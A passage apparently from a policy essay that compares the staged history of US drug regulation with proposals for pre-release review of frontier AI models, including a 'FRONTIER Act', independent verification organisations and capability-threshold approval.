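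The same discussion used the history of American drug regulation to show that the burden of proof can shift in stages. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration did not object in time. Congress did not require the agency's approval, or proof that a drug works, until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Each step built on the agency's existing staff and methods, but each also followed a disaster, and the essay is about a disaster that nobody would survive to learn from.

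The FRONTIER Act would not go even as far as the 1938 stage. A company would have to hire an IVO and respond to its reports, but it would not need a favourable report before releasing a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the company challenged it. Anthropic's plan is closer to approval before release because it would let the government block a model after a bad assessment.

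A law could require approval only for models that reach a stated level of dangerous ability, such as giving novices real help with a biological weapon. Requiring it for every update to every chatbot would be slow and would probably protect large companies from smaller competitors. If an IVO could not rule out the danger in a model the law covered, it would have to say so, and the company would have to wait for approval.
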